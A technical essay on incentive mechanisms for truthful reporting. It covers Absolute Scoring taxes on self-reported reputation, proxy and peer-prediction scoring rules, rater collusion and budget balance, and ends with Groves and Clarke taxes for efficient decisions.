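An operator can obtain an exact number from a participant by checking the report against its own inexact observation. The participant already knows the exact number, so the observation only has to ensure that an honest report incurs the lowest tax on average.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, study the same device in forecasting. Normally a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, which is impractical for a question about travel to Mars by 2030. They instead score the forecast immediately against a proxy, such as an adjusted average of other people's forecasts. They prove that a quadratic score against a proxy is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, so the proxy can differ from the true probability on any particular occasion.

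A very crude observation is therefore enough to induce an honest report. Suppose 80% of a seller's transactions go well and the operator audits one at random, recording 1 if it went well and 0 if it didn't. The record is always at least 0.2 away from the true quality, but it averages 0.8. If the seller reports $x$ and is charged the squared difference between the report and the record, the expected charge is $0.8(1-x)^2 + 0.2x^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0.8$. The seller doesn't need to know how noisy the audit is, only that it is right on average.

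Squaring the gap is essential here. If the operator charged the plain distance between report and record, the expected charge would be $0.8(1-x)+0.2x$, and the seller would report 1. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) sets out the general rule that squared error rewards reporting the mean and absolute error rewards reporting the median. The mean and median are equal under the normal distribution that Naghizadeh and Liu assume, but they differ in many real audits. Mismatching the error measure and the reported statistic can change a ranking. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares five forecasters, and squared error and absolute error rank the best two in opposite orders when applied to their predicted means. Applying absolute error to their medians gives the same order as squared error on the means.

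The argument also requires that the participant learn nothing about the particular observation before it reports. A seller that recognises the audited purchase and knows it went well will report 1, whatever its overall quality. In general, participants report their best guess of the observation, which equals their true quality only if they have no other information about that observation.

The operator could instead publish its observations and collect no reports. With normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average absolute error of each index would be $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$, or about $0.80\sigma$. For three sellers and $\sigma = 0.1$, the expected total error is 0.24, compared with the 0.20 that occurred in the example above. The operator could reduce the expected error to a tenth by averaging 100 independent observations of each seller, but with truth types, Absolute Scoring reduces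 it to zero using one observation of each.

### The size of the tax

Image types gain from a higher index, so the size of the charge now matters. Naghizadeh and Liu analyse only the tax given above, but the effect of multiplying it by a number $c$ follows from the formulas. An image type chooses its report $x$ to maximise

$$g_i(x) - c\left[(x-r_{ii})^2+\sigma_{0i}^2\right] + \text{rebate}.$$

It stops exaggerating when the gain from a slightly higher index equals the increase in the charge, $g_i'(x) = 2c(x-r_{ii})$. Its report is therefore

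$$x_{ii}^* = r_{ii} + \frac{g_i'(x_{ii}^*)}{2c},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For a mixed type, the overstatement is $1-\lambda$ times as large for the same marginal gain. Take $g_i(x) = x$ and a participant that puts 99% of the weight on accuracy. Without a tax it reported 1, but with $c = 1$ it overstates its quality by only 0.005.

For a pure image type, $c = 1$ is far too weak. If seller 1 in the example is an image type with $g_1(x) = x$, claiming 1.0 instead of 0.8 earns it 0.2 and raises its expected charge by only 0.04. With $c = 10$, the same claim would raise the charge by 0.4, and the seller's best report would be 0.85.

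The budget balances for any $c$, because multiplying every tax by the same number leaves the sum at zero. But a larger $c$ also magnifies the random part of each tax. The table gives the overstatement of an image type with $g_i(x) = x$. The last column is the standard deviation of each tax when all three participants are honest and the operator's observations have independent normal noise with $\sigma = 0.1$.

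| $c$ | Overstatement | Standard deviation of an honest participant's tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.173 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.866 |

To keep exaggeration to 0.01, the operator must accept random payments almost as large as the value of moving from the worst possible index to the best. Halving the exaggeration always doubles the standard deviation of the payments. More accurate observation eases this trade-off because halving $\sigma$ at the same $c$ cuts the standard deviation to a quarter.

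The operator may accept less precision if it only wants to do better than publishing its observations. With $c = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, Absolute Scoring is guaranteed a lower expected error if image types with $g_i(x)=x$ make up less than 16% of participants. With $c$ above about 6.3, it does better even if everyone is an image type. Naghizadeh and Liu add up these errors using the marginal gain at the true quality. This somewhat overstates the total when $g_i$ is curved, because the gain from a higher index has already shrunk by the time the participant stops.

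The model assumes that participants care only about average payments. If they are risk-averse and the noise is normal and independent, an honest report is still best for a truth type, since moving away from the centre of the distribution makes large charges more likely. But they may prefer not to join. With the single-transaction audit, risk aversion also changes the report. If a seller with a quality of 0.8 reports honestly, it owes $0.04c$ after a good transaction and $0.64c$ after a bad one, so a risk-averse seller would report a little less than 0.8 to reduce the larger charge.

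Auditing fewer participants has the same effect as reducing the tax. If the operator audits each participant with probability $q$ and charges only those it audits, an image type overstates its quality by $g_i'/(2cq)$. Auditing one participant in ten and multiplying the charge by ten leaves the incentive unchanged, but concentrates the payments on the few who are audited.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, examine what happens when penalties are limited. Students mark their own home exams, and a teacher can retest some of them in class. Everyone wants a high grade, and a retest is right only on average. In one of their mechanisms, a student who reports a score $\hat t$ faces a retest with probability $\hat t$. Those who escape it receive $\hat t + \tfrac14$, and those who score $s$ in the retest receive $2s - \tfrac34$. For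 a student whose true level is $t$, the expected grade works out as

$$\tfrac14 + t^2 - (\hat t - t)^2.$$

The penalty for a lie is again the square of its size. There are no payments and the teacher retests only some students, but honest students receive grades up to 0.25 too high on average, and an unlucky one can receive −0.75. Meir and colleagues find that a teacher who wants both accurate grades and few retests must be able to impose larger penalties. If grades can't fall below zero, they conjecture that no valid mechanism improves on mixing two crude policies, retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks. A reputation operator faces a similar constraint if participants can't afford large taxes.

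Another reason a large tax may still be worth having is that a real seller might have to review its records to learn its true quality, and the tax can make that review worthwhile. If the seller's uncertainty about its quality has a variance of 0.01, learning the truth saves it $0.01c$ in expected charges, so a review that costs 0.05 pays only if $c$ is above 5. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) make the corresponding point about people who rate others, whose payments an operator can scale up until effort is worthwhile.

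The charge doesn't have to be equally steep everywhere. Squared error belongs to a family of charges, known as Bregman functions, that all make the mean the best report:

$$\phi(R_{0i}) - \phi(x_{ii}) - \phi'(x_{ii})(R_{0i}-x_{ii}),$$

where $\phi$ is any strictly convex function. Setting $\phi(z) = cz^2$ gives the charge used so far. In general, an image type overstates its quality by $g_i'/\phi''$, with both terms taken at its report, so the operator can choose where exaggeration is expensive. Boutilier recommends steep penalties only near the points where a false forecast would change the decision. If buyers avoid sellers rated below 0.6, the operator could make the charge steep around 0.6 and gentler elsewhere, accepting larger errors in places where they matter less.

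Collusion weakens the tax. Naghizadeh and Liu call Absolute Scoring naturally collusion-proof, since it uses no cross-reports. But image types can collude through the rebates. If $m$ of the $K$ participants coordinate their reports, a fraction $(m-1)/(K-1)$ of every charge on a member goes back to the other members. When they maximise their combined payoff, each overstates its quality by

$$\frac{g_i'}{2c}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K-m}.$$

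With 11 participants, a group of six exaggerates twice as much as its members would acting separately. If all 11 coordinate, every charge returns to the group in full, so the tax does not deter exaggeration.

### When the observation is biased

Suppose the operator's audits miss some problems, so that its observations are 0.1 too high on average. A seller with a quality of 0.8 who knows this will report 0.9, the expected observation. If all the sellers know about the bias, every index is 0.1 too high (up to the maximum of 1). Raising $c$ doesn't help, because it only makes reports follow the biased observation more closely. The operator can't detect the bias from its accounts either, because the taxes still sum to zero and the average charge is the same as it would be with honest reports and unbiased audits.

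Participants who are unaware of the bias still report their true quality. Each then owes an extra 0.01 on average when $c = 1$, and part of that money goes to better-informed participants through the rebates. Witkowski and colleagues point out that only those who know about a bias can take advantage of it, which they think forecasters are unlikely to do. That is harder to assume here because Naghizadeh and Liu's participants know the distribution of the operator's observations. Naghizadeh and Liu acknowledge that with bias the analysis depends on who knows about it.

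Bias in the operator's observations removes most of the reports' accuracy advantage over publishing the observations directly. With a bias of 0.1 and normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, a published observation is off by 0.117 on average, while a fully informed truth type's report is off by 0.10.

An operator can also create a bias by cutting observations above 1 back to 1. For a seller with a quality of 0.95 and $\sigma = 0.1$, this lowers the average observation to 0.93, so the seller reports 0.93. The operator should calculate the tax from the original observations, including those above 1.

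An operator that knows the size of a bias can correct for it. Suppose an auditor classifies 10% of good transactions as bad and 30% of bad ones as good. A seller of quality $r$ then has an average record of $0.9r + 0.3(1-r) = 0.3 + 0.6r$. The operator can subtract 0.3 from each record and divide by 0.6, which makes the average $r$. A good record now counts as 1.17 and a bad one as −0.5, and the variance is 2.8 times as large as before. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) deals with the same kind of two-valued signal and, when the error rates are known, aims for a score that keeps the ranking a strictly proper rule would give if the truth were available. No correction can work if a good record is equally likely after good and bad transactions, because the audit then carries no information.

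### Participants who are harder to observe

Even an honest participant owes an expected charge of $\sigma_{0i}^2$. If the operator observes everyone equally well, the rebate cancels this on average and the expected tax is zero. Otherwise, the expected tax on an honest participant is

$$E[t_i] = c\left(\sigma_{0i}^2 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma_{0j}^2\right).$$

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.1 for two established sellers and 0.3 for a new one with few transactions to audit. With $c = 1$, the new seller pays 0.08 on average and each established seller receives 0.04, even though everyone is honest and the budget balances.

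This undermines Naghizadeh and Liu's claim that the mechanism is individually rational in every environment, meaning that participants always want to join. Their proof compares a truth type's loss from judging others unaided with its zero loss from using exact indices, but leaves out the tax. Liu repeats this comparison in the slides, while allowing the operator's noise to differ between participants.

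The new seller is a counterexample if it is a truth type with $f_i(x) = x^2$ and observes the other two with a standard deviation of 0.1. Staying out costs it 0.01 for each of them, or 0.02 in total, while joining costs it 0.08. The proposition holds when the operator's noise is the same for everyone, and also when the differences are small compared with the value of accurate indices. (Image types make joining less attractive still to a truth type that values accuracy.)

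Noise can also depend on quality. In the single-transaction audit, the variance is $r(1-r)$, or 0.25 for a seller of quality 0.5 and 0.09 for one of quality 0.9. Witkowski and colleagues describe the same effect in forecasting, where a perfect forecaster's score averages 0.75 on an event with probability 0.5 and 0.91 on one with probability 0.1. They warn that average scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. Likewise, a high tax is not by itself evidence of a dishonest report.

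If the operator knows each $\sigma_{0i}^2$, it can subtract that amount from the corresponding charge before calculating the rebates. This makes every honest participant's expected tax zero without changing the incentives or the balance. Dividing each charge by $\sigma_{0i}^2$ would also equalise the expected charges, but it would penalise exaggeration least for the participants who are hardest to observe.

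Estimating the noise from the self-report is a mistake. If the operator subtracted $x(1-x)$ from the charge in the single-transaction audit, a seller of quality 0.8 would do best to report 0.65, because a report closer to 0.5 earns a larger deduction. A safer method is to make two independent, unbiased observations, $R_{0i}$ and $R_{0i}'$, and replace the squared gap with the product

$$(x_{ii}-R_{0i})(x_{ii}-R_{0i}').$$

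The expected value of this product is $(x_{ii}-r_{ii})^2$, so honest participants owe nothing on average however noisy the observations are, and the operator doesn't need to know the variance. The charge is negative when the report falls between the two observations, but the taxes still sum to zero. The operator must audit every participant twice, including those with few transactions to examine.

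## Taxing reports against another participant's report

An operator that observes nothing cannot run Absolute Scoring in its original form, because it has nothing to compare a self-report with. Naghizadeh and Liu substitute a report from another participant. They arrange the participants in a random ring, in which $N_i$ comes just before $N_{i+1}$ and the last participant comes just before the first. Each participant submits a self-report, which the operator publishes as its index, and cross-reports on the others. The operator uses only the cross-report on the next participant in the ring. Write $d_i = |x_{ii}-x_{(i-1)i}|$ for the gap between what $N_i$ reports about itself and what its predecessor reports about it. The tax is

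$$t_i = d_i - \sum_{j\notin\{i,\,i+1\}}\frac{d_j}{K-2}.$$

$N_i$'s charge equals its own gap. Its rebate is a share of the charges on the other participants, excluding the charge on $N_{i+1}$ because that charge depends on $N_i$'s cross-report. The mechanism splits each charge equally among the $K-2$ participants who cannot influence it, so the taxes sum to zero for every set of reports. The ring needs at least three participants.

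To see why the exception matters, suppose five users observe one another without error, and all report honestly except $N_1$, which understates $N_2$'s quality by 0.2. $N_2$ then owes 0.2. Under the rebate rule from Absolute Scoring, which excludes only a participant's own charge from its rebate, the operator would divide this money among the other four users, including $N_1$.

| Tax on | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ | $N_4$ | $N_5$ | Sum |
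|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pool ($N_1$ shares in $N_2$'s charge) | −0.050 | 0.200 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 | 0 |
| Correct pool | 0 | 0.200 | −0.067 | −0.067 | −0.067 | 0 |

With the wrong pool, $N_1$ earns 0.05 by slandering its neighbour. The budget balances either way, so the operator would not find the mistake in its accounts.

The charge is the absolute gap between the two reports rather than its square, so a participant minimizes the expected charge by reporting the median of what the predecessor might say. If the noise is normal and the predecessor is honest and unbiased, that median is the true quality. If cross-reports were verdicts of 1 or 0, the operator would have to square the gap, as with single-transaction audits, but the budget would still balance.

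### What keeps the cross-reports honest

The argument for honest cross-reports is weaker. Naghizadeh and Liu reason that $N_i$ will report what it observed because it foresees that $N_{i+1}$ will respond to an unbiased cross-report with a truthful self-report. But $N_{i+1}$ chooses its self-report without seeing the cross-report, so it can respond only to what it expects $N_i$ to report. $N_i$'s actual cross-report changes neither $N_{i+1}$'s index nor $N_i$'s own tax. $N_i$ gets the same payoff whatever it reports about its neighbour, so honesty is only one of many best replies.

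Honesty is still a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but so is everyone reporting 1 about both itself and its successor. All charges are then zero, and no participant gains by changing only its own reports. Truth types are worse off than under honesty because the indices are wrong, but no single participant can correct them.

The operator could give $N_i$ a stake by publishing the cross-reports first. $N_{i+1}$ would then copy $N_i$'s report to avoid a charge, so a truth type would have a reason to report its best estimate. But the index would contain all the noise in $N_i$'s observation, and the operator would lose the exact answers that make the mechanism attractive.

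Naghizadeh and Liu instead add a second layer of tax, mainly to deter cliques. The operator also compares $N_i$'s cross-report on $N_{i+1}$ with what $N_{i-1}$ reports about the same participant. If $d_i' = |x_{i(i+1)}-x_{(i-1)(i+1)}|$ is the gap between these two cross-reports, the addition to $N_i$'s tax is

$$d_i' - \sum_{j\notin\{i,\,i+1\}}\frac{d_j'}{K-2}.$$

The rebate again excludes every charge that $N_i$ can influence, and the second layer's budget balances separately. $N_i$'s cross-report now affects its own tax, so it remains to check whether honest reporting minimises the new charge.

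The published proof doesn't establish this. It covers reports of the form $aR_{i(i+1)}+b$ and gives $a=1$ and $b=r_{i+1}$, the target's true quality, as the values that minimize the expected gap, but such a report would average twice the true quality. The proof's formula is smallest at $a=0$ and $b=r_{i+1}$, which means ignoring the observation and reporting the true quality. $N_i$ can't do that because it doesn't know the true quality. If it knows nothing except its own observation, that observation is its best guess of what $N_{i-1}$ will report, so honesty is still the best reply.

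Prior information changes the result. Suppose qualities in the group follow a normal distribution around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and observations have noise of the same size. If a rater observes 0.5, its best estimate of the target's quality is 0.6, halfway between the observation and the group average. It also expects an honest $N_{i-1}$ to report 0.6, so it reports 0.6 to minimise its charge. A target whose quality is 0.5 then faces a cross-report that averages 0.6, so it also claims 0.6. The extra tax has moved the index 0.1 away from the truth. Without that tax, the rater would have been indifferent and might have reported honestly.

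The second layer also leaves one report untaxed. $N_{i-1}$'s report on $N_{i+1}$ serves only as the benchmark for $N_i$, and $N_{i-1}$ neither gains nor loses by it. The operator could tax that report too, by comparing all the reports on the same target, but this would make the shading worse. If the others are honest, the rater that observed 0.5 reports 0.6. If the others also move halfway towards the average, it does better to report 0.65, and if they then respond in the same way, it does better to report 0.675. Among reports that are a weighted average of the observation and 0.7, this process stops only when everyone reports 0.7 and the reports contain no information.

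### Scoring the forecast behind a report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) avoids this problem by having the operator do the shading. In its peer-prediction method, a rater reports only what it observed. Assuming that report is true, the operator calculates the probability of each possible report from another rater, the reference rater. It then applies a strictly proper scoring rule to this forecast and the reference rater's actual report. Under such a rule, the rater's payment is highest on average when the forecast matches its own belief. In the example above, the operator would turn a report of 0.5 into a forecast centred on 0.6, so the rater would have no reason to adjust its report.

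Their own example has two types of product, $H$ and $L$, which are equally likely. A rater of an $H$ product has a good experience, $h$, with probability 0.85 and a bad one, $l$, with probability 0.15. For an $L$ product the probability of $h$ is 0.45. Overall, a rater observes $h$ 65% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a rater that observed $l$ believes the product is of type $H$ with probability $0.15\times0.5/0.35 = 0.21$. It therefore expects the reference rater to observe $h$ with probability

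$$0.85\times0.21+0.45\times0.79 = 0.54.$$

After observing $h$, the corresponding probability is 0.71 (the 2004 draft misprints it as 0.51 in one place).

These numbers show what goes wrong if the operator simply pays for agreement. A rater with a bad experience still thinks it more likely than not that the next rater had a good one, so it reports $h$. The logarithmic scoring rule instead pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the reference rater reported:

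| | Reference rater reports $h$ | Reference rater reports $l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports $h$ | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Rater reports $l$ | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.77 |

All the scores are negative, but the operator can add a constant without affecting the incentives. A rater that observed $l$ expects −0.69 if it reports $l$ and −0.76 if it reports $h$. A rater that observed $h$ expects −0.60 if it reports $h$ and −0.67 if it reports $l$. Honesty is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a rater expects a lower score from lying if the others are honest. This result holds as long as different observations lead to different forecasts, which Miller and colleagues show is true except by coincidence.

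Other proper scoring rules also work. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the forecast probability approaches zero, which is a problem if raters can't pay large amounts, while the quadratic rule keeps payments bounded. The quadratic rule also suits sites that collect star ratings instead of detailed reports. Miller and colleagues prove that under this rule, with two product types and star ratings that divide the probability of a good product into equal steps, raters do best to choose the star rating that contains their true observation. They leave open whether this extends to more than two types.

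The mechanism depends heavily on the operator knowing what the raters believe. The operator needs the probability of each type and the chance of each observation for each type, which Miller and colleagues suggest estimating from past ratings. Suppose the operator thinks $H$ and $L$ are equally likely, but one rater has good reason to believe the chance of $H$ is 90%. Even after observing $l$, this rater expects the reference rater to observe $h$ with probability 0.73. That is much closer to the operator's forecast after a report of $h$ (0.71) than after a report of $l$ (0.54), so the rater reports $h$. The operator can fix this by letting raters report their prior beliefs too, preferably before they try the product, because a more accurate forecast raises their expected score.

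*Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2005) describes another rule, which pays for a report only if the next report on the same service matches it. Raters can hold any private beliefs as long as they think the next user will probably have the same experience they did. This assumption can be reasonable for an automated service whose faults persist from one user to the next, but it fails in the two-type example.

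### Making one rater settle another's score

To balance the budget, the operator has to charge each score to somebody. If it charged the score to the rater that earned it, the two would cancel and the incentive would disappear. If it charged the reference rater, that rater could reduce its bill by changing its report. A third rater must therefore settle the score. Write $r(i)$ for rater $i$'s reference rater, $s_i$ for rater $i$'s score, and $b(i)$ for the rater whose score $i$ settles. The tax on rater $i$ is

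$$t_i = s_{b(i)} - s_i, \qquad b(i)\neq i, \quad r(b(i))\neq i.$$

Each rater pays exactly one score and each score is paid by exactly one rater, so every $s_i$ is added once and subtracted once, and the taxes sum to zero whatever the raters report. The two conditions ensure that a rater's report doesn't affect the score that rater pays. *Eliciting Honest Feedback in Electronic Markets* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) had already proposed charging each payment to someone other than the rater whose report is being predicted.

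If three raters form a ring, where rater 1's reference is rater 2, rater 2's is rater 3 and rater 3's is rater 1, the conditions require each rater to settle its reference rater's score. Suppose they report $h$, $h$ and $l$.

| | Report | Reference report | Score | Score it settles | Net payment received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | $h$ | $h$ | −0.34 | −1.24 | +0.90 |
| Rater 2 | $h$ | $l$ | −1.24 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
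| Rater 3 | $l$ | $h$ | −0.62 | −0.34 | −0.28 |

Settling a negative score means receiving money, which is why rater 1 comes out ahead. The net payments sum to zero. All three raters may have been honest, yet rater 2 pays 0.62 because the next rater had a different experience. Over many rounds an honest rater's gains and losses cancel if all raters observe equally well. A rater with less precise observations earns lower scores than the ones it settles and loses on average. (Bonds can stop raters from leaving when they owe money, but they don't change who gains and who loses.)

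Reversing the settlements would reward misreporting. If rater 1 settled rater 3's score, which depends on rater 1's report, then after observing $h$ rater 1 could report $l$ and gain 0.68 on average from the settlement, while losing only 0.06 on its own score.

The operator can multiply all the scores by any positive number and the budget will still balance. It might do this to make observing worth the effort or to outweigh an outside interest. A rater that observed $l$ loses only 0.07 by reporting $h$, so if the seller offers it a favour worth 1 for a good report, the operator must multiply the scores by about 15. In the example, rater 2 would then pay about 9.3 after reporting honestly. As in Absolute Scoring, stronger incentives make the random part of the payments larger.

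Peer prediction does not use what the rated participant knows about itself, but an operator could combine it with the ring mechanism. Three raters of the same target would settle their peer-prediction payments among themselves, and the operator would then compare the target's self-report with one of their cross-reports. Each rater would have a strict incentive to report its observation, which the ring mechanism alone does not provide. The rater whose cross-report the operator uses must not receive any share of the target's charge.

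### Reports that arrive one at a time

On a rating site, later users benefit from seeing earlier reports. Miller and colleagues adapt the method to this setting by scoring each rater against the next and having the rater after that pay the score. For example, rater 5's score depends on the reports of raters 5 and 6, and rater 7 pays it but reports too late to influence it. The budget doesn't quite balance, because the first two raters pay nobody's score. After $n$ raters, the operator must cover the two most recent scores, $s_{n-1}+s_n$, however long the sequence is.

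The operator updates its beliefs about the product after every report, which weakens the incentive to report honestly as evidence accumulates. In the two-type example, five reports of $h$ in a row raise the probability of type $H$ from 50% to 96%. An honest report of $l$ is then most surprising, but a sixth rater who observes $l$ expects to lose only 0.007 by reporting $h$, a tenth of what the first rater would have lost. The operator would have to multiply the scores by ten to keep the incentive the same.

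In a finite sequence, the last rater has no successor, so the operator can't score its report. If that report is unreliable, the previous rater has no reason to be honest, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier rater. To prevent this, the operator can divide the raters into closed rings and keep the reports in each ring secret until all its members have reported. With ten raters, it might use one ring of four followed by two rings of three. The budget balances exactly within each ring, and members of later rings can still read the reports from earlier ones.

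Miller and colleagues also suggest a less restrictive arrangement, in which the operator hides the first rater's report until the end and uses it to score the last two raters. But the first rater pays the last rater's score. This breaks their own balancing rule, because the first rater's report determines that score.

### Agreeing without looking

A rater is honest under peer prediction because it expects the others to be honest. If it expects them to report $h$ whatever they observe, it should also report $h$, which then scores −0.34, while $l$ scores −0.62. Always reporting $h$ is therefore also an equilibrium, and before balancing it scores higher than honesty, which averages −0.63. Jurca and Faltings found the same in an example with the spherical scoring rule, where a rater with a good experience expects 0.79 if everyone is honest and receives 0.95 if everyone always reports a good experience.

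According to *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009), this problem affects every such scheme with two possible reports and a single reference report. To make honesty a strict equilibrium, the operator must pay more for matching the reference report than for contradicting it. Honest raters sometimes contradict each other, and then earn less than they would for a match. Their average pay is therefore below the larger of the two payments for a match, which every member of a group can earn by always giving the report it rewards.

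With a balanced budget, if all raters always report $h$, each scores −0.34 and has another rater's score of −0.34 subtracted, so each ends up with zero. If the operator had instead added 0.63 to every score so that honest raters broke even on average, raters who all always reported $h$ would each have taken 0.29 from the operator. When the budget balances exactly, the raters as a group cannot take money from the operator, whatever they report and however they share the proceeds.

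But exact balance also means that the group earns nothing extra by being honest. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, observe that a related mechanism's zero-sum payments make all equilibria pay equally. Here, raters who always report $h$ receive zero for certain. Honest raters receive zero on average, but they have to examine the product and accept uncertain payments like those in the table. Raters who dislike risk or effort would therefore prefer to report $h$ without examining the product.

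Exact balance doesn't protect honest raters from collusion either. Miller and colleagues were unsure whether a few colluding raters could profit at the expense of the rest, but in the ring of three they can. If raters 1 and 2 always report $l$ and rater 3 is honest, the pair gains 0.31 per round on average, and rater 3 loses the same amount.

The ring version of Absolute Scoring has a similar weakness. In the five-user example, $N_1$ gains nothing by understating $N_2$'s quality, but its friend $N_4$ receives 0.067. $N_4$ can benefit $N_1$ in return by understating $N_5$'s quality, since $N_1$ receives a share of that charge. The second layer of tax makes this unprofitable for a pair. If $N_5$ reports honestly on $N_2$, the false cross-report costs $N_1$ a further 0.2, while $N_4$ receives only 0.133 in total. If $N_3$ also belongs to the clique, however, $N_3$ and $N_4$ together receive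 0.267 and the clique profits again. This is consistent with Naghizadeh and Liu, who expect cliques to gain little unless they are large compared with the whole population.

A secret, random ring makes collusion harder, because members of a small clique don't know whether the operator will compare them with each other. In a group of 11 with a clique of three, each clique member has a 0.2 probability of following another clique member in the ring. Miller and colleagues likewise suggest drawing reference raters only after all the reports are in. Randomness doesn't prevent collusion if everyone has joined the agreement, because any reference rater will give the agreed answer.

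### Paying more when raters are honest

An operator can break such an agreement with reports it knows to be true, such as those from an independent inspector. Jurca and Faltings (2005) propose comparing raters with a trusted report some of the time, but the necessary share can be high. In the two-type example, suppose everyone else always reports $h$. A rater that observed $l$ will report it only if it thinks the reference report is $h$ with a probability below 63%. Since a trusted report is $h$ with probability 54%, the operator must use trusted reports in more than 80% of comparisons. Multiplying every payment by the same number doesn't reduce this share, but increasing only the payments for trusted comparisons does. If those payments are 40 times as large as the others, one trusted comparison in ten is enough. The operator is then relying on outside observation again, with large payments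 on the rare occasions when it is available.

Without trusted reports, the operator can compare each report with several others. In the 2009 paper, Jurca and Faltings take the example of a plumber who is good with probability 0.8. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one 15%. Even a good plumber has the occasional unhappy customer, so unanimous praise is a little suspicious. Their scheme for four raters pays most when all but one of the other three agree with the report:

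| Payment for | No other positive report | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A negative report | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | tiny |
| A positive report | tiny | 0 | 6.29 | 0 |

If the other raters are honest, an honest report earns at least 1 more on average than a lie. Raters who all report "positive" receive nothing, and any of them can gain the tiny payment by switching to "negative". The same holds in reverse if all report "negative". Jurca and Faltings prove that such a scheme needs at least four raters, because it must reward each answer in a case where the raters aren't unanimous, and with fewer raters there aren't enough cases. An honest rater earns 1.82 on average. The operator can reduce this to 1.30 by allowing dishonest equilibria that pay less than honesty.

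The protection has limits. If raters can agree on different strategies for different members, dishonest equilibria always exist, though the operator can still ensure that some members earn less in them than they would by being honest. If raters talk after observing, strict incentives for honesty are impossible. Suppose a rater knows that exactly two of the others will report "positive". For honesty to be strictly better, a negative report must pay more than a positive one after a bad experience and less after a good one. But the payment depends only on the reports, so each report pays the same after either experience. If all raters collude and can pay each other, they will choose the reports that earn the most in total.

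Kong and Schoenebeck design a mechanism for an operator that doesn't know the raters' prior beliefs. Each rater reports an observation and a forecast of what the others observed. The mechanism pays raters individually for agreement but pays the group for disagreement. Raters who know one another's strategies earn more individually by agreeing, but this reduces the group payment. With more than three raters, honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all follow the same strategy, except when they all swap the labels, reporting "bad" for good and "good" for bad, which pays the same as honesty. They prove that no mechanism of this kind can rule out such swaps in every setting, but they consider the swaps unnatural because all the raters would have to coordinate on them.

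Schemes that pay an honest group more than a dishonest one can balance in expectation, but not at every set of reports, because exact balance fixes the group's total at zero. In the plumber example, the operator could charge each rater a fixed fee of 1.82, which does not affect what anyone reports. Honest raters would break even on average, and raters who all reported "positive" would lose 1.82 each. But the operator would bear the risk. With honest raters, it would keep about 7.3 in the 69% of rounds when the reports are unanimous or evenly split. It would lose about 11.6 when exactly one rater was dissatisfied, and about 29.8 when exactly one was satisfied.

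## Why efficient taxes often leave a surplus or a deficit

Absolute Scoring and the ring mechanisms balance because the operator wants only accurate reports and can pass each charge to people who had no influence on it. Many operators instead want the efficient decision, meaning the one worth most to the participants in total. For example, when a group of sellers decides whether to set up a shared inspection system, each seller knows what the system would be worth to it and may gain by misstating that value. Taxes can still make honesty the best choice, but they rarely balance.

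### The Groves tax

Let $v_i(k)$ be the value of option $k$ to participant $i$, and $\hat v_i(k)$ the value that $i$ reports. The operator chooses the option $k^*$ with the highest total reported value and collects

$$t_i = h_i(\hat v_{-i}) - \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(k^*).$$

The sum is what the decision is worth to everyone else, and $i$ receives this amount. The term $h_i$ can be anything that depends only on the others' reports. Participant $i$'s payoff is therefore

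$$v_i(k^*) + \sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(k^*) - h_i(\hat v_{-i}).$$

Nothing $i$ reports can change $h_i$. The other two terms add up to the total value of the decision, using $i$'s true value and the others' reported values. If $i$ is honest, the operator chooses the option that maximises this total. Lying therefore cannot increase $i$'s payoff, whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

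In Clarke's version, $h_i$ is the highest total value the others could achieve without $i$, so the tax equals the harm $i$'s presence does to them. This version is also called the pivotal mechanism, because only those who change the decision pay. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the winner deprives the runner-up of the item and so pays the runner-up's bid. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), economists before 1970 generally thought efficient provision of public goods was impossible because people would hide their true willingness to pay. The results of Clarke (1971) and Groves (1973) therefore came as a surprise.

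### A project and a trade

Suppose the inspection system costs 60, which three sellers would split equally. It is worth 60 to seller 1 and 5 to each of the others, so their net values after paying 20 each are 40, −15 and −15. The total is 10, so building is efficient. Without seller 1, the other two would reject the project. Seller 1's presence leaves them 30 worse off in total, so seller 1 pays a Clarke tax of 30. Sellers 2 and 3 don't change the decision and pay no tax.

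The operator now has a surplus of 30. If nobody receives it, the three sellers together are worse off than if they had never considered the project, since they gain 10 from it and pay 30 in tax. But handing the money back could encourage sellers to exaggerate their losses. If the operator gave each seller a third, seller 2 could report a loss of 24 instead of 15. The project would still go ahead, seller 1's tax would rise to 39, and seller 2's refund would rise from 10 to 13. If seller 3 did the same, the reported total would be −8 and the group would lose a worthwhile project.

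A trade produces a deficit instead. If a buyer values a good at 10 and its owner values it at 6, they should trade. The buyer pays 6 because the seller loses a good worth 6 when the buyer is present, and the seller receives 10 because the buyer gains a good worth 10 when the seller is present. Each trader ends up 4 better off, but the trade creates a gain of only 4, so the operator must add the other 4.

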